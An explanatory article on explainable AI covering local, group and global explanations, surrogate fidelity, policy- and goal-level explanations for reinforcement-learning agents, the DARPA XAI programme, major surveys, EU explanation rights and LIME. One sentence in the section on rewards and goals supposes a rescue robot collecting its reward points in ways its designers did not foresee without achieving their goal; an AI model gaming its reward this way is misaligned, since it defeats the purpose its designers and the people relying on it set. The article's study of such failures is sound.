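# Explaining AI decisions at several levels, from single decisions to long-term goals

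## What does it mean to explain an AI's decisions at several levels?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems' behaviour understandable to people. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme under that name to develop systems that users could understand and trust to the right degree. The field matters because many of the most accurate models are very hard to follow, even for the engineers who build them. Researchers speak of "levels" of explanation, but they use the word for two different things. One is how many decisions an explanation covers, from a single decision to thousands. The other is whether it explains only an action or also the purpose that the action serves.

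A bank might use a learned model to score loan applicants. The model takes each applicant's yearly income, existing debt and number of late payments in the past year, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 0.5. Each applicant gets one score, and no further decisions follow.

A rescue robot in a collapsed building is a different sort of system. As it clears rubble to reach a victim, each action changes the situation in which it must choose the next one. Moving a slab is useful only because of what the robot can do afterwards.

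### Breadth of cases, and reach in time and purpose

For the loan model, levels differ in how many cases an explanation covers. A *local explanation* covers one decision, such as why the bank refused a particular applicant, and perhaps its close neighbours. A *group explanation* (some papers use "cohort" or "regional") covers a set of similar cases, such as applicants with low incomes. A *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour over all the inputs it is meant for.

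Questions about the robot's decisions also differ in how far into the future they extend, regardless of how many cases they cover. From the nearest to the furthest, someone may ask why it lifted this slab, what plan the lifting was part of, what general rule it follows in choosing actions, or what goal the whole effort serves.

Two statements show that the scales are independent. "The robot lifts slabs lighter than 40 kilograms and drives round heavier ones" covers every slab the robot meets but doesn't explain why it lifts them. "The robot lifted this slab because the shortest route to the victim runs behind it" covers only one slab but connects the decision to the robot's goal.

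| | One case | Many cases |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Why did the robot lift this slab? | Which slabs does the robot lift, and which does it drive round? |
| Plan or goal | What did lifting this slab make possible later in the mission? | What outcome do the robot's actions serve across all its missions? |

The loan model fits only in the top row. One score does not lead to another for the same applicant, so the only good answer to what the model was aiming at is the training objective its designers chose.

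### Models, black boxes and surrogates

Here, a *model* is a function that takes an input and returns an output, using internal numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. It is a *black box* when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its workings directly. The bank's engineers may have every number inside the loan model and still be unable to work out from them why it refuses an applicant.

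The bank can avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. Otherwise it can keep the black box and add a *post-hoc explanation*, which is produced after training for a model that is not understandable by itself. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues built their well-known taxonomy of the field around this division. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* that the post-hoc route leaves the model unchanged and so doesn't reduce its performance, whereas readable models are often less accurate. The drawback is that the explanation is separate from the model and can differ from what the model actually does.

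A *feature attribution* is a common kind of post-hoc explanation that gives each input feature a number measuring how much it contributed to the output. Suppose an applicant called Maria earns €24,000, owes €6,000 and has never paid late. She scores 0.41, while the average applicant scores 0.62. An attribution might divide the difference of −0.21 into −0.25 for her debt, −0.02 for her income and +0.06 for her clean payment record.

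Another kind is a *surrogate model*, a simple, readable model trained to imitate a complex one. Unlike other simple models, a surrogate learns from the complex model's outputs. Fossemò and colleagues collected the food preferences of 54 people, with 210 pairs of recipes for each person, and trained neural networks to predict which of two recipes a person would prefer. They then used a logic-learning program to find readable rules that reproduce the networks' answers. The program learned from the networks' predictions and did not need the people's own answers. A good surrogate therefore repeats a network's mistakes, such as wrongly predicting that someone prefers a fish recipe.

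*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. In the recipe study, the researchers estimated it by comparing the rules' answers with the network's answers on a sample of pairs. High fidelity is not evidence that the model is accurate or fair.

### The formal definitions of local and global

Researchers often use "local" and "global" loosely. Fossemò and colleagues give both words an exact form, which they generalise from LIME, a 2016 method for explaining single predictions. Let $f: X \to Y$ be the black box, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be a class of candidate models that take the same inputs. Two measures come next. The error $L(T, f, A)$ expresses how badly a candidate $T$ imitates $f$ on a region $A$ of the input space. The complexity $\Omega(T)$ expresses how hard $T$ is to read, and might simply count its rules. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a complexity limit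 $\kappa$. Then $T$ is an explanation of $f$ on $A$ if

$$L(T, f, A) \le \inf_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} L(T', f, A) + \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Omega(T) \le \kappa.$$

$T$ imitates the black box on that region as well as any candidate, to within the tolerance, and is simple enough to read.

Local and global explanations differ only in the region of inputs they cover. A local explanation of the decision on an input $x^*$ covers the ball $B_r(x^*) = \{x \in X : d(x, x^*) \le r\}$, which contains every input within distance $r$ of $x^*$. A global explanation covers $X_{\text{rel}}$, the part of the input space that is relevant to the task.

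Suppose the loan model in effect applies two rules, though nobody at the bank knows it. Among applicants who earn less than €30,000, it refuses those with more than €5,000 of debt. Among applicants who earn €30,000 or more, it ignores debt and refuses those with more than two late payments. Suppose also that 300 out of 1,000 applicants, including Maria, earn less than €30,000.

Among people much like Maria, the rule "refuse if debt exceeds €5,000" agrees with the model every time. With a single condition it is about as readable as a rule can be, and it is a local explanation of her refusal. Over all 1,000 applicants, suppose that the best rule with a single condition is "refuse if there are more than two late payments". It agrees with the model on all 700 higher earners and on 180 of the others, which makes 880 agreements and a fidelity of 88%. It would also approve Maria, whom the model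 refuses. (Agreement among explanations of the same system goes by the name of *coherence*, and these two lack it.)

Whether the late-payment rule counts as a global explanation depends on what else the class $\mathcal{T}$ contains. The error is the share of applicants on whom the rule and the model disagree, here 0.12. If the class contains only rules with one condition, none has a lower error, so the late-payment rule qualifies even with a tolerance of zero, although it disagrees with the model on 120 applicants. If the class also contains rules that combine income, debt and late payments, one of those has an error of zero. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a limit of one condition, no global explanation then exists, because the combined rules exceed the limit and every one-condition rule has an error of at least 0.12.

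The definition compares a surrogate's error with that of the best candidate in its class, so a surrogate can satisfy it and still have poor fidelity if every candidate does. Anyone who presents a surrogate should also report its fidelity.

The local definition also has a weakness, because someone has to choose the distance $d$ and the radius. They have to decide whether €1,000 of extra debt moves an applicant further from Maria than one late payment does, and no fact about the model determines the answer. Once the radius is wide enough to include people who earn more than €30,000, the debt rule starts to fail.

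### Two senses of "global"

A global explanation in this formal sense is a match between outputs. Many people who ask how a model works as a whole want a description of the mechanism that produces those outputs. Fossemò and colleagues use both senses in the same paper. Their review of earlier work describes global techniques as attempts to capture the overall decision logic of the black box, which sounds like mechanism, but their formal definition sets conditions only on error and complexity, not on how the black box arrives at its answers.

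The difference is easy to miss because a good summary of decisions often reads like a description of a mechanism. Suppose another loan model also receives each applicant's postcode and bases its decisions only on that, refusing everyone in four postcodes. Among the bank's current applicants, the people in those postcodes are exactly the people with more than two late payments. A surrogate with the rule "refuse if there are more than two late payments" agrees with the model on every applicant, so its fidelity is 100%. The rule is a correct summary of the decisions but a false account of what the model computes. The bank would find this out when a punctual payer moved into one of the four postcodes and the model refused them, since the rule would not.

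To tell the two accounts apart, we need to test unusual inputs, such as the punctual payer in the wrong district, or inspect the model's internals. Checking more applicants of the usual kind doesn't help, because both accounts predict the same decisions for them. A local explanation can also describe a mechanism, by tracing which computations inside the model led to one refusal. Whether an explanation gives a summary or a mechanism is therefore a separate question from whether it covers many cases or one.

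### States, actions, policies and values

Explaining systems that choose one action after another requires some more terms. Most are standard in reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving a numerical signal. The system is called the *agent*. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, how the rubble lies, how much charge the battery has and where the victim probably is. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in that state, such as lifting or driving forward. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads towards some outcome.

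A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Mathematically it resembles the loan model, with situations as inputs and actions as outputs. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action, and designers use it to mark good and bad results. The *value* of a state $s$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy:

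$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s \,\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the next action, $r_2$ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

Suppose the robot gets 100 points for reaching the victim and loses one point for every action, with $\gamma = 1$. A slab blocks the shorter route. The current state has a value of 93 under a policy of clearing the slab, because lifting it takes three actions and driving on to the victim takes four more. The value is 80 under a policy of driving around the slab, which takes twenty actions. The next reward is the same under both policies, a loss of one point. The 13-point difference comes from later rewards, so an explanation that covers only the current action leaves it out.

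A feature attribution for the action "lift" might put most of its weight on the camera pixels that show the slab. It could correctly identify which parts of the input moved the policy's output, yet the victim would not appear in it. A *goal-level explanation* explains the action by the outcome it serves, here reaching the victim. A *policy-level explanation* describes how the agent tends to act over many situations and steps, for instance that the robot clears an obstacle whenever going around it would take longer. Because a policy covers every situation, such an explanation spans many cases as well as a long period, which may be one reason people treat "global" as if it meant "long-term" without noticing.

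An agent's reward can differ from its goal. The designers specify the reward, but the goal in a goal-level explanation is the outcome that the agent's behaviour actually serves. If the robot found a way to collect its points that its designers hadn't foreseen, it would earn the reward without achieving the goal they had in mind.

### Who asks for which level

A refused applicant wants an explanation of her own case. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026) that people who cannot see why an algorithm decided against them cannot tell whether the decision was fair or challenge it if it was wrong.

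In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice, 2025), the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a real applicant of this kind, whom it calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This described the method in general, and an Austrian court found that it did not let her understand her own score. It may also not have fitted her case, since a Vienna court later saw clear signs that the information CK had received, which showed very good credit standing, contradicted the profiling behind the refusal.

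The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the other information. Even someone who cares about only one decision may need other people's cases to test its explanation.

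A developer often starts from one odd decision and has to find out whether it is part of a pattern. If the loan model refuses Maria because of her €6,000 debt, the developer will next check how it treats low earners as a group. To repair a fault, the developer also needs to know how the model reaches its decisions, since a summary of them does not show what to change.

An auditor asks about the model's decisions across everyone, such as whether it treats men and women alike, or the residents of two districts. A surrogate can help even if the auditor never sees the training data because, as Fossemò and colleagues point out, their method only needs to query the model on sampled inputs. But as the postcode example shows, a surrogate with perfect fidelity could still hide the dependence the auditor is looking for.

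The operator who supervises the rescue robot has only seconds to spare and mostly needs to know its plan and goal, including where it is heading and what it will do when it gets there. Over weeks of work, the operator also needs some understanding of the robot's policy to know when to step in.

Several European Union laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, give people a right to an explanation of decisions that algorithms make or help to make. The rights in these two laws are both local. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR covers significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In CK's case (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a list of every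 step is enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be. The words "actually applied" seem to require that this local explanation describe the real mechanism, so one that merely fits the outcome would not be enough. Article 86 of the AI Act, in the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, also covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even where a loan officer makes the final decision. Credit scoring of individuals is high-risk, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (Leaseurope, 2026). The organisation must explain the main elements of the individual decision and the system's part in it, unless other EU law already provides the right. Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the rules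 that classify such systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, and a paper from the Council of the EU on the proposed delay concluded that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. The right therefore probably has no practical effect until then. Even after that date, it will not cover a private bank's scoring model that was already in use, unless the bank or its supplier changes the design significantly.

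## How do the DARPA programme and the main surveys frame the problem?

DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. In the call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the explanations are intended for end users, who depend on a system's decisions or advice, such as intelligence analysts or drone operators.

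### Three parts of one definition

Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. For the bank's loan model, these tasks need explanations at different levels. The rationale for refusing Maria is a local explanation. Describing strengths and weaknesses takes group explanations, because the bank has to compare the model's mistakes across kinds of applicant, such as low and high earners. Describing future behaviour takes a global explanation, because it includes decisions about people who have not applied yet. For the rescue robot, describing future behaviour takes a policy-level explanation.

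Doing well at one part does not guarantee doing well at the others. A loan officer may know that the model refused Maria a loan because of her debt, but not know how often it wrongly refuses people like her.

The definition is vague about goals. The robot's "rationale" for lifting a slab could be the slab's weight or the victim behind it. The programme's list of users' questions doesn't resolve this, because none of them is about what the system is trying to achieve. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) is a set of slides for prospective bidders, with questions running from "Why did you do that?" to "When do you fail?", and the 2019 article has six. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" are about a single decision. "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" are about kinds of situation. Answering "How do I correct an error?"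 requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

### Strategies and test problems

DARPA expected progress from three strategies. *Deep explanation* means changing or adding to a deep neural network so that people can more easily understand what it has learned. A team might train a second network to explain the original network's output, much as other networks caption images. *Interpretable models* are understandable from the start, for instance because they represent causes explicitly. *Model induction* means experimenting on a black box to fit a surrogate model.

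The strategies are ways of making an explanation, and a team could use any of them at more than one level. Rutgers University's team explained a model by selecting the examples that would best teach a person how it decides. The team's interface could do this for the full model, a part the user picked out, or a single case the user submitted.

DARPA also chose two kinds of test problem. In *data analytics*, a model classifies events in large collections of video, images and text, and an analyst decides which of its recommendations to report. In *autonomy*, an agent such as a simulated drone learns a policy, and an operator reviews its missions and decides which future tasks to give it. An explanation of one past action helps with that decision only if the operator can generalise from it. The data analytics problem resembles the loan model, and the autonomy problem resembles the rescue robot.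 Of the eleven teams that built systems, three worked on both problems, three on autonomy alone and five on data analytics alone.

### How DARPA measured understanding

DARPA judged explanations by their effect on the people who received them. Its evaluation plan covered user satisfaction, task performance, trust, the ability to correct errors, and the user's *mental model*, or picture of how the system works. Gunning and Aha list "understanding individual decisions" and "understanding the overall model" as separate measures of the mental model. They also list judging the system's strengths and weaknesses, predicting what it will do, and predicting how to intervene.

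This separation is one of the more useful parts of the framework. Suppose a loan officer reads an attribution for Maria's refusal and concludes that the model penalises debt at every income. The officer now understands her case but misunderstands the model, which ignores debt among people who earn €30,000 or more. Researchers who gave each participant a single comprehension score could miss this.

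Asking people whether they understand isn't enough either. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Hoffman and colleagues, warns that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems. Researchers can instead have users draw a diagram of the system's causal connections or state changes, then compare it with an expert's. For a sequential agent, such a diagram could show whether someone understands the agent's policy or only a few of its actions.

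### Two systems with several levels

The team from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built a system with a performer, which carries out a task, and an explainer, which discusses it with the user. The performer represents what it perceives and plans as a *parse graph*, a branching diagram that breaks a scene or task into parts and records how they relate in space, time and cause. The explainer finds the part of the graph relevant to the user's question.

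It can then explain at three levels. *Composition* covers how the system assembled its conclusion from parts and context, and how confident it was. *Causality* covers what would happen if the system took some other action. *Utility* covers why it chose as it did. In the rescue example, a composition explanation might describe the straight edges and the shadow that led the robot to recognise a slab. A causal explanation would compare lifting the slab with driving round it, and a utility explanation would include the value of reaching the victim sooner.

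All of these can concern one decision. UCLA's levels lead from perception towards purpose. In the terms used earlier, they extend an explanation's reach but not its breadth, so someone who wanted to know which slabs the robot lifts in general would need a further explanation.

The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built COGLE, short for "common ground learning and explanation", to explain a simulated drone. PARC wanted users to learn what information the drone uses, whether it understands how things work, and what its goals are. COGLE stores the drone's task knowledge in *K-models*, whose lower levels model actions with local effects and whose higher levels model actions with longer-range effects. Turning to avoid a tree would presumably belong at a lower level, and choosing which side of a mountain to approach from at a higher one.

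One of COGLE's interfaces shows a mission on a map and divides the flight path into segments that it can explain separately. Another lets users examine what the drone is competent to do and predict how it will perform. COGLE therefore comes closer than UCLA's levels to explaining the policy, partly by combining learned abstractions into readable policies that match those the drone has learned. These readable policies are surrogates, so they are a good guide to the drone's long-range choices only where they match its learned policies closely. Layering the knowledge doesn't guarantee coherence either, because an explanation of one turn could be right even if the explanation of the whole route was wrong.

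### What the user studies found

Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from July 2021, that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's crowdworking site, and researchers guided the other 1,900. These totals combine many studies of different systems.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions, but preference is weak evidence of understanding. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially so in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse. Letting users give the system advice raised trust much more than explanations alone did. None of these findings compares explanations at different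 levels.

A study by Rutgers and GE Healthcare looked more directly at whether people can predict a model's behaviour. The system classified medical images for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and explained each answer with examples it had learned from. Radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. So they had learned something about the model, but someone who can predict a model's answers may still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

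Despite their limits, these studies set the programme apart from most of the field. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7%, had validated their methods with people, rather than the 30% or 40% they had expected.

### The agent that had memorised its moves

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) is an unusually frank account of one team's work in the programme. The team began with Amidar, a 1980s arcade game in which the player covers the paths of a board while avoiding enemies. They trained an agent with DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, until it regularly finished all or most of the first level. The agent seemed to play cleverly, sometimes moving towards an enemy and turning into a side path at the last moment.

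The team wanted to say that the agent went west to avoid an enemy, and that without the enemy it would have kept going. This is a *counterfactual* explanation, a description of what the system would have done in a different situation. To produce it, they altered the situation and observed whether the agent's choice changed, but they found no consistent pattern in its reactions.

After much debugging, Druce and colleagues began to suspect the agent instead of their explanation software. They tested it on boards with fewer or no enemies, with some paths already covered, or with the player moved elsewhere. Its score fell sharply in every case. They concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had learned no general rule. They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and can't say what would happen in a different scene.

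They call the agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable", which seems too strong. "It repeats memorised moves and fails when the board changes" is a policy-level explanation, and a user can learn a lot from it about the agent's weaknesses and future behaviour. The goal-level explanation fails, because the agent's moves did not depend in any consistent way on the enemies it appeared to be avoiding. The drop in score alone would not establish this, since an agent can pursue a goal incompetently. The erratic reactions to altered boards are better evidence.

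Other games and algorithms had similar problems. In CoinRun, a game designed to give agents many different levels to train on, DQN coped with 80% of new levels after training on 10,000. PPO, a method that learns a policy directly, coped with 90%. The team also tested MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of its environment, on balancing a pole. It did best for up to 50 steps, the length of its planning window, but came second of the three over 500. These were small agents trained on narrow tasks, so the numbers are weak evidence about today's far more broadly trained systems. The method is more relevant to those systems. Before explaining an agent's action by a goal, researchers can change the circumstances that matter to the goal and check whether the action changes too.

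Even a sound counterfactual can be hard to express in terms a user understands. Someone may want to know whether a vision system would have detected a pedestrian in brighter clothing, but the system's inputs are pixels, not clothes. Druce and colleagues therefore trained a separate causal model that related the agent's actions to things a user could name. With it, they almost always found many different changes that would have altered a decision, and they had no good way to rank them. In an example they borrow from philosophy, some dead flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people mention only the gardener.

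The team's main user study used a small battle in the computer game StarCraft II. A participant commanded two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers had "poisoned" the AI so that it failed in about a third of the attack waves. For example, it might stop shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd.

Participants played without the AI, then with it, and then with it again after seeing explanations of its actions. Their mental models and scores improved after the explanations, while the team found no evidence of significant improvement without them. Many participants not only chose when to use the AI but also lured enemies out of the quarter where it would fail. The interface explained one action at a time, so they had apparently worked out a rule for many situations from explanations of single decisions.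 They had help, including a tutorial led by an experimenter and contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour. The explained rounds also came last, so practice may account for part of the gain.

Even so, some participants kept wrong mental models. They rejected correct explanations because they thought no human would fail that way, or decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible. Others attributed goals and feelings to the AI. One said, "It is scared of the big enemies." Participants described an AI with simple behaviour, such as attacking the nearest enemy, as if it had beliefs and tactics. It seems that people may invent a goal-level explanation when they aren't given one.

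### Must an explainable model perform worse?

DARPA chose its strategies partly in response to a supposed trade-off between performance and explainability. Gunning and Aha write that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the hardest to explain, while the most explainable, such as decision trees, are the least accurate. They illustrate this with a graph they label "notional", so it shows a view of the field rather than measurements.

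Turek's slides include some evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Guided Zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, finds the evidence in an image that a classifier relied on for its initial answer. It compares this with the evidence from training and can then correct the answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The classifier was still a deep network that nobody could read, so these gains are evidence that explaining a model can improve it, but they don't show that a readable model can be as accurate.

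The size of any trade-off also depends on the level of explanation. A post-hoc explanation of Maria's refusal does not reduce the loan model's accuracy, but a bank that requires a model a person can read from end to end may have to accept lower accuracy. Performance may also mean how well a human and a machine do together. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one whose behaviour is hard to predict.

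Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accept that the trade-off exists but add that people who understand a system better can correct its deficiencies. The evidence from the DARPA programme seems to support the second point.

### The review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues

Their review, published in a journal in 2020, covers about 400 works and starts from DARPA's statement of its aims. The authors object that DARPA mentions only understanding and trust, and leaves out purposes such as fairness and finding causes. They also think that whether an explanation is clear depends on its audience. They define explainable AI as AI that gives a particular audience "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

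The definition specifies who an explanation is for but not how much it should cover. The authors list nine purposes of explanation and match each to audiences. Fairness, for example, matters to regulators and to the people affected by decisions. But fairness is a single entry for both groups, although a regulator checking for it needs to see a pattern across many applicants and Maria needs the reasons in her own case.

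The review uses the word "levels" for three degrees of transparency in models that need no post-hoc explanation, each of which includes the ones before it. In an *algorithmically transparent* model, a user can understand how the model gets from any input to its output, and can explore it fully by mathematical analysis. In a *decomposable* model, a person can understand every input, parameter and calculation without extra tools. A *simulatable* model is simple enough for a person to think through as a whole.

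These degrees of readability affect which local and global explanations are easy to produce. Suppose the bank used 2,000 plain rules about income, debt and late payments. An officer could find and read the rule that applied to Maria, so a local explanation would take almost no effort. But no officer could keep all 2,000 rules in mind, so the model would be decomposable but not simulatable, and the bank might still want a surrogate to get an overview of it.

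For models that are not transparent, the review sorts post-hoc explanations into six families:

- text explanations, which put the model's results or workings into words or symbols
- visual explanations
- local explanations
- explanations by example
- explanations by simplification, meaning surrogate models
- feature relevance explanations, meaning feature attributions

Five of the families are named for the form of an explanation or how it is made. "Local explanations" is named for how much an explanation covers, so it overlaps with the others. The attribution for Maria's refusal is both a local explanation and a feature relevance explanation, and a small decision tree fitted to applicants like her is both a local explanation and a simplification.

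The review covers global explanations, since rebuilding a whole model in simpler form produces one, but it has no family called "global". A reader who wants an account of an entire model has to look through several families. Worse, the scheme lists "local" as one technique among six rather than as one end of a scale, so it doesn't lead readers to ask how a local explanation relates to a global one, or what to do when the two conflict.

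The authors' wording makes "local" broader than it is in most of the field. They describe local explanations as dividing up the "solution space" and explaining simpler parts of it that are relevant to the whole model. Read literally, this fits a group explanation, such as the debt rule for applicants earning under €30,000, at least as well as an explanation of one refusal. In a note to one diagram, they mention that people may want to explain a single example, the output classes or the dataset besides the model, but they did not build the six families around those targets.

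This scheme only partly covers agents. The review lists autonomous vehicles among the applications that need explanations, and several of the families apply to policies. An engineer could compute feature relevance for the robot's decision to lift a slab, or fit a simpler model to its policy. But the definition, the degrees of transparency and the six families don't address sequences of actions, plans or rewards, so they cover which slabs the robot lifts but not the purpose of lifting them.

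### Taxonomies for agents that learn by reward

Researchers working on explainable reinforcement learning have had to fill this gap, and they disagree about how to do it. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) trace recent interest in the subject to the DARPA programme. They reviewed 49 papers and sorted the methods by the part of the agent each explains.

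*Feature importance* explanations give the immediate context of a single action. *Learning process* explanations cover the training experiences that shaped the agent, or parts of its task, such as the reward and how the environment responds to actions. *Policy-level* explanations describe long-term behaviour.

Some of the policy-level methods build a summary from the moments when the agent's choice matters most. They use the *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps to its policy $\pi$. A method by Amir and Amir from 2018 measures the importance of a state as

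$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

If the robot at the slab can either lift it, with an action value of 93, or start driving round it, with a value of 80, the state's importance is the difference, 13. In an open corridor, where its best and worst actions differ less, the importance might be only 2. A short summary would therefore show an operator the robot at the slab. Milani and colleagues point out that such summaries favour extreme moments and do little to show how those moments fit together.

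Every category has a drawback. Feature importance explanations give no information about plans or subtasks. Policy-level explanations are summaries, so they leave out detail. Learning process explanations usually require preparation. For instance, designers must split the reward into meaningful parts before training starts if they want to explain an action by the separate rewards it was expected to bring. The taxonomy covers an agent's objectives mainly in this last category, through its reward. It has no separate category for goals, although an agent's goal can differ from its reward.

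Milani and colleagues also warn against plausible stories that have no basis in how the agent makes decisions, and against presenting correlations as causes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes a related argument about widely used general-purpose tools for explaining models, including LIME. User studies could at least show whether people draw the wrong conclusions, but only 12 of the 49 papers included one.

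*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026; first circulated in 2025) covers more than 250 papers. Saulières finds no consensus on how to classify them, and classifies each method by what it explains and how. A method can explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a single action.

The sequence is a useful addition because an operator may want to know why the robot spent twenty minutes in one corridor, which involves more than one action but much less than a whole policy. But Saulières has no separate target for goals either. Goals appear in particular methods, such as *hierarchical policies*, in which a high-level policy chooses a subtask and low-level policies carry it out. Saulières lists 20 such works, 12 of which focus on making the policy interpretable. Researchers originally developed the approach to improve performance.

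The two surveys put some of the same work at different levels. Milani and colleagues place agents whose policy is a readable decision tree under feature importance, because a person can look up the reasons for each action in the tree. Saulières places them under the policy, because the main product is a readable policy and explanations of actions follow from it. Both placements are reasonable, since the level depends on what the person wants to know. Someone can follow one branch to understand a single action or study the whole tree to understand the policy.

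### Dazeley's levels

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, Dazeley and colleagues (2021) want agents to combine several types of explanation and adjust them to different users, as people do in conversation. They connect this framework to a scheme they developed separately, in which explanations at higher levels draw on more of what the agent takes into account.

A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian illustrates the scheme. An explanation at the level of *reaction* describes what the car perceived, in this case that it did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. An explanation at the level of *disposition* describes the car's own motives, such as staying in the right-hand lane for an approaching exit. A *social* explanation describes what the car thought someone else intended, for instance that the pedestrian was giving way. A *cultural* explanation refers to shared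 expectations, in this case that the car had the right of way and assumed the pedestrian would expect it to continue. The final, *reflective* level concerns the explanation itself, including how the system produced and selected it.

Of these framings, only this one has a separate level for motives. But its levels don't indicate how many cases an explanation covers. All five explanations of the collision are about one event, and none describes how the car usually responds to pedestrians.

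The higher levels also assume a lot about the agent. A social explanation is true only if the car represents other people's intentions and acts on them. For a network that merely reacts to its input, the explanation would be one of the plausible stories that Milani and colleagues warn about, like the StarCraft players' belief that the AI was scared.

Some causes also lie outside the agent. Dazeley's example recalls the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to the investigators' preliminary findings, the car's sensors registered her about six seconds before impact, and the software determined that emergency braking was necessary 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour. A full explanation would have to include this human decision.

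The table compares the framings. "Partly" means that a framing includes the level only within some broader category.

| Framing | One decision | Set of similar cases | Whole model or policy | Plan or sequence of actions | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's definition | Yes, as rationale | Yes, as strengths and weaknesses | Yes, as future behaviour | Partly, within future behaviour | Unclear; depends on the meaning of "rationale" |
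| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Yes, in several families | Yes, within "local explanations" | Partly, mostly within simplification | No | No |
| Milani and colleagues | Yes, as feature importance | Partly, within policy level | Yes, as policy level | Partly, within policy level | Partly, through the reward |
| Saulières | Yes, as action | No separate target | Yes, as policy | Yes, as sequence | No separate target |
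| Dazeley and colleagues | Yes, at every level | No | No | Partly, as subgoals within disposition | Yes, as disposition |

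## How is a single decision explained?

All five framings include explanations of single decisions. LIME, Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals are four well-known methods that can explain why Maria's application was refused. They all work on a black box because they need only the model's outputs for altered versions of her application. They differ in which alterations they try and what they report, so they also support different conclusions about other applicants.

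### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that a simple linear formula can approximate a complicated model close to one case, even if it fits badly elsewhere. An engineer at the bank would apply it to Maria like this:

1. Generate several thousand fictional applicants by randomly changing Maria's income, debt and late payments.
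2. Run the loan model on each of them and record the scores.
3. Give each fictional applicant a weight, which is larger the more they resemble Maria.
4. Select at most $K$ features and fit a linear formula in those features to the weighted scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

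Here $f$ is the loan model, $g$ is a candidate formula from the class $G$, and $z'$ is a readable version of the sample $z$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ rules out formulas with more than $K$ features. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from Maria grows, so the neighbourhood fades out gradually, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$.

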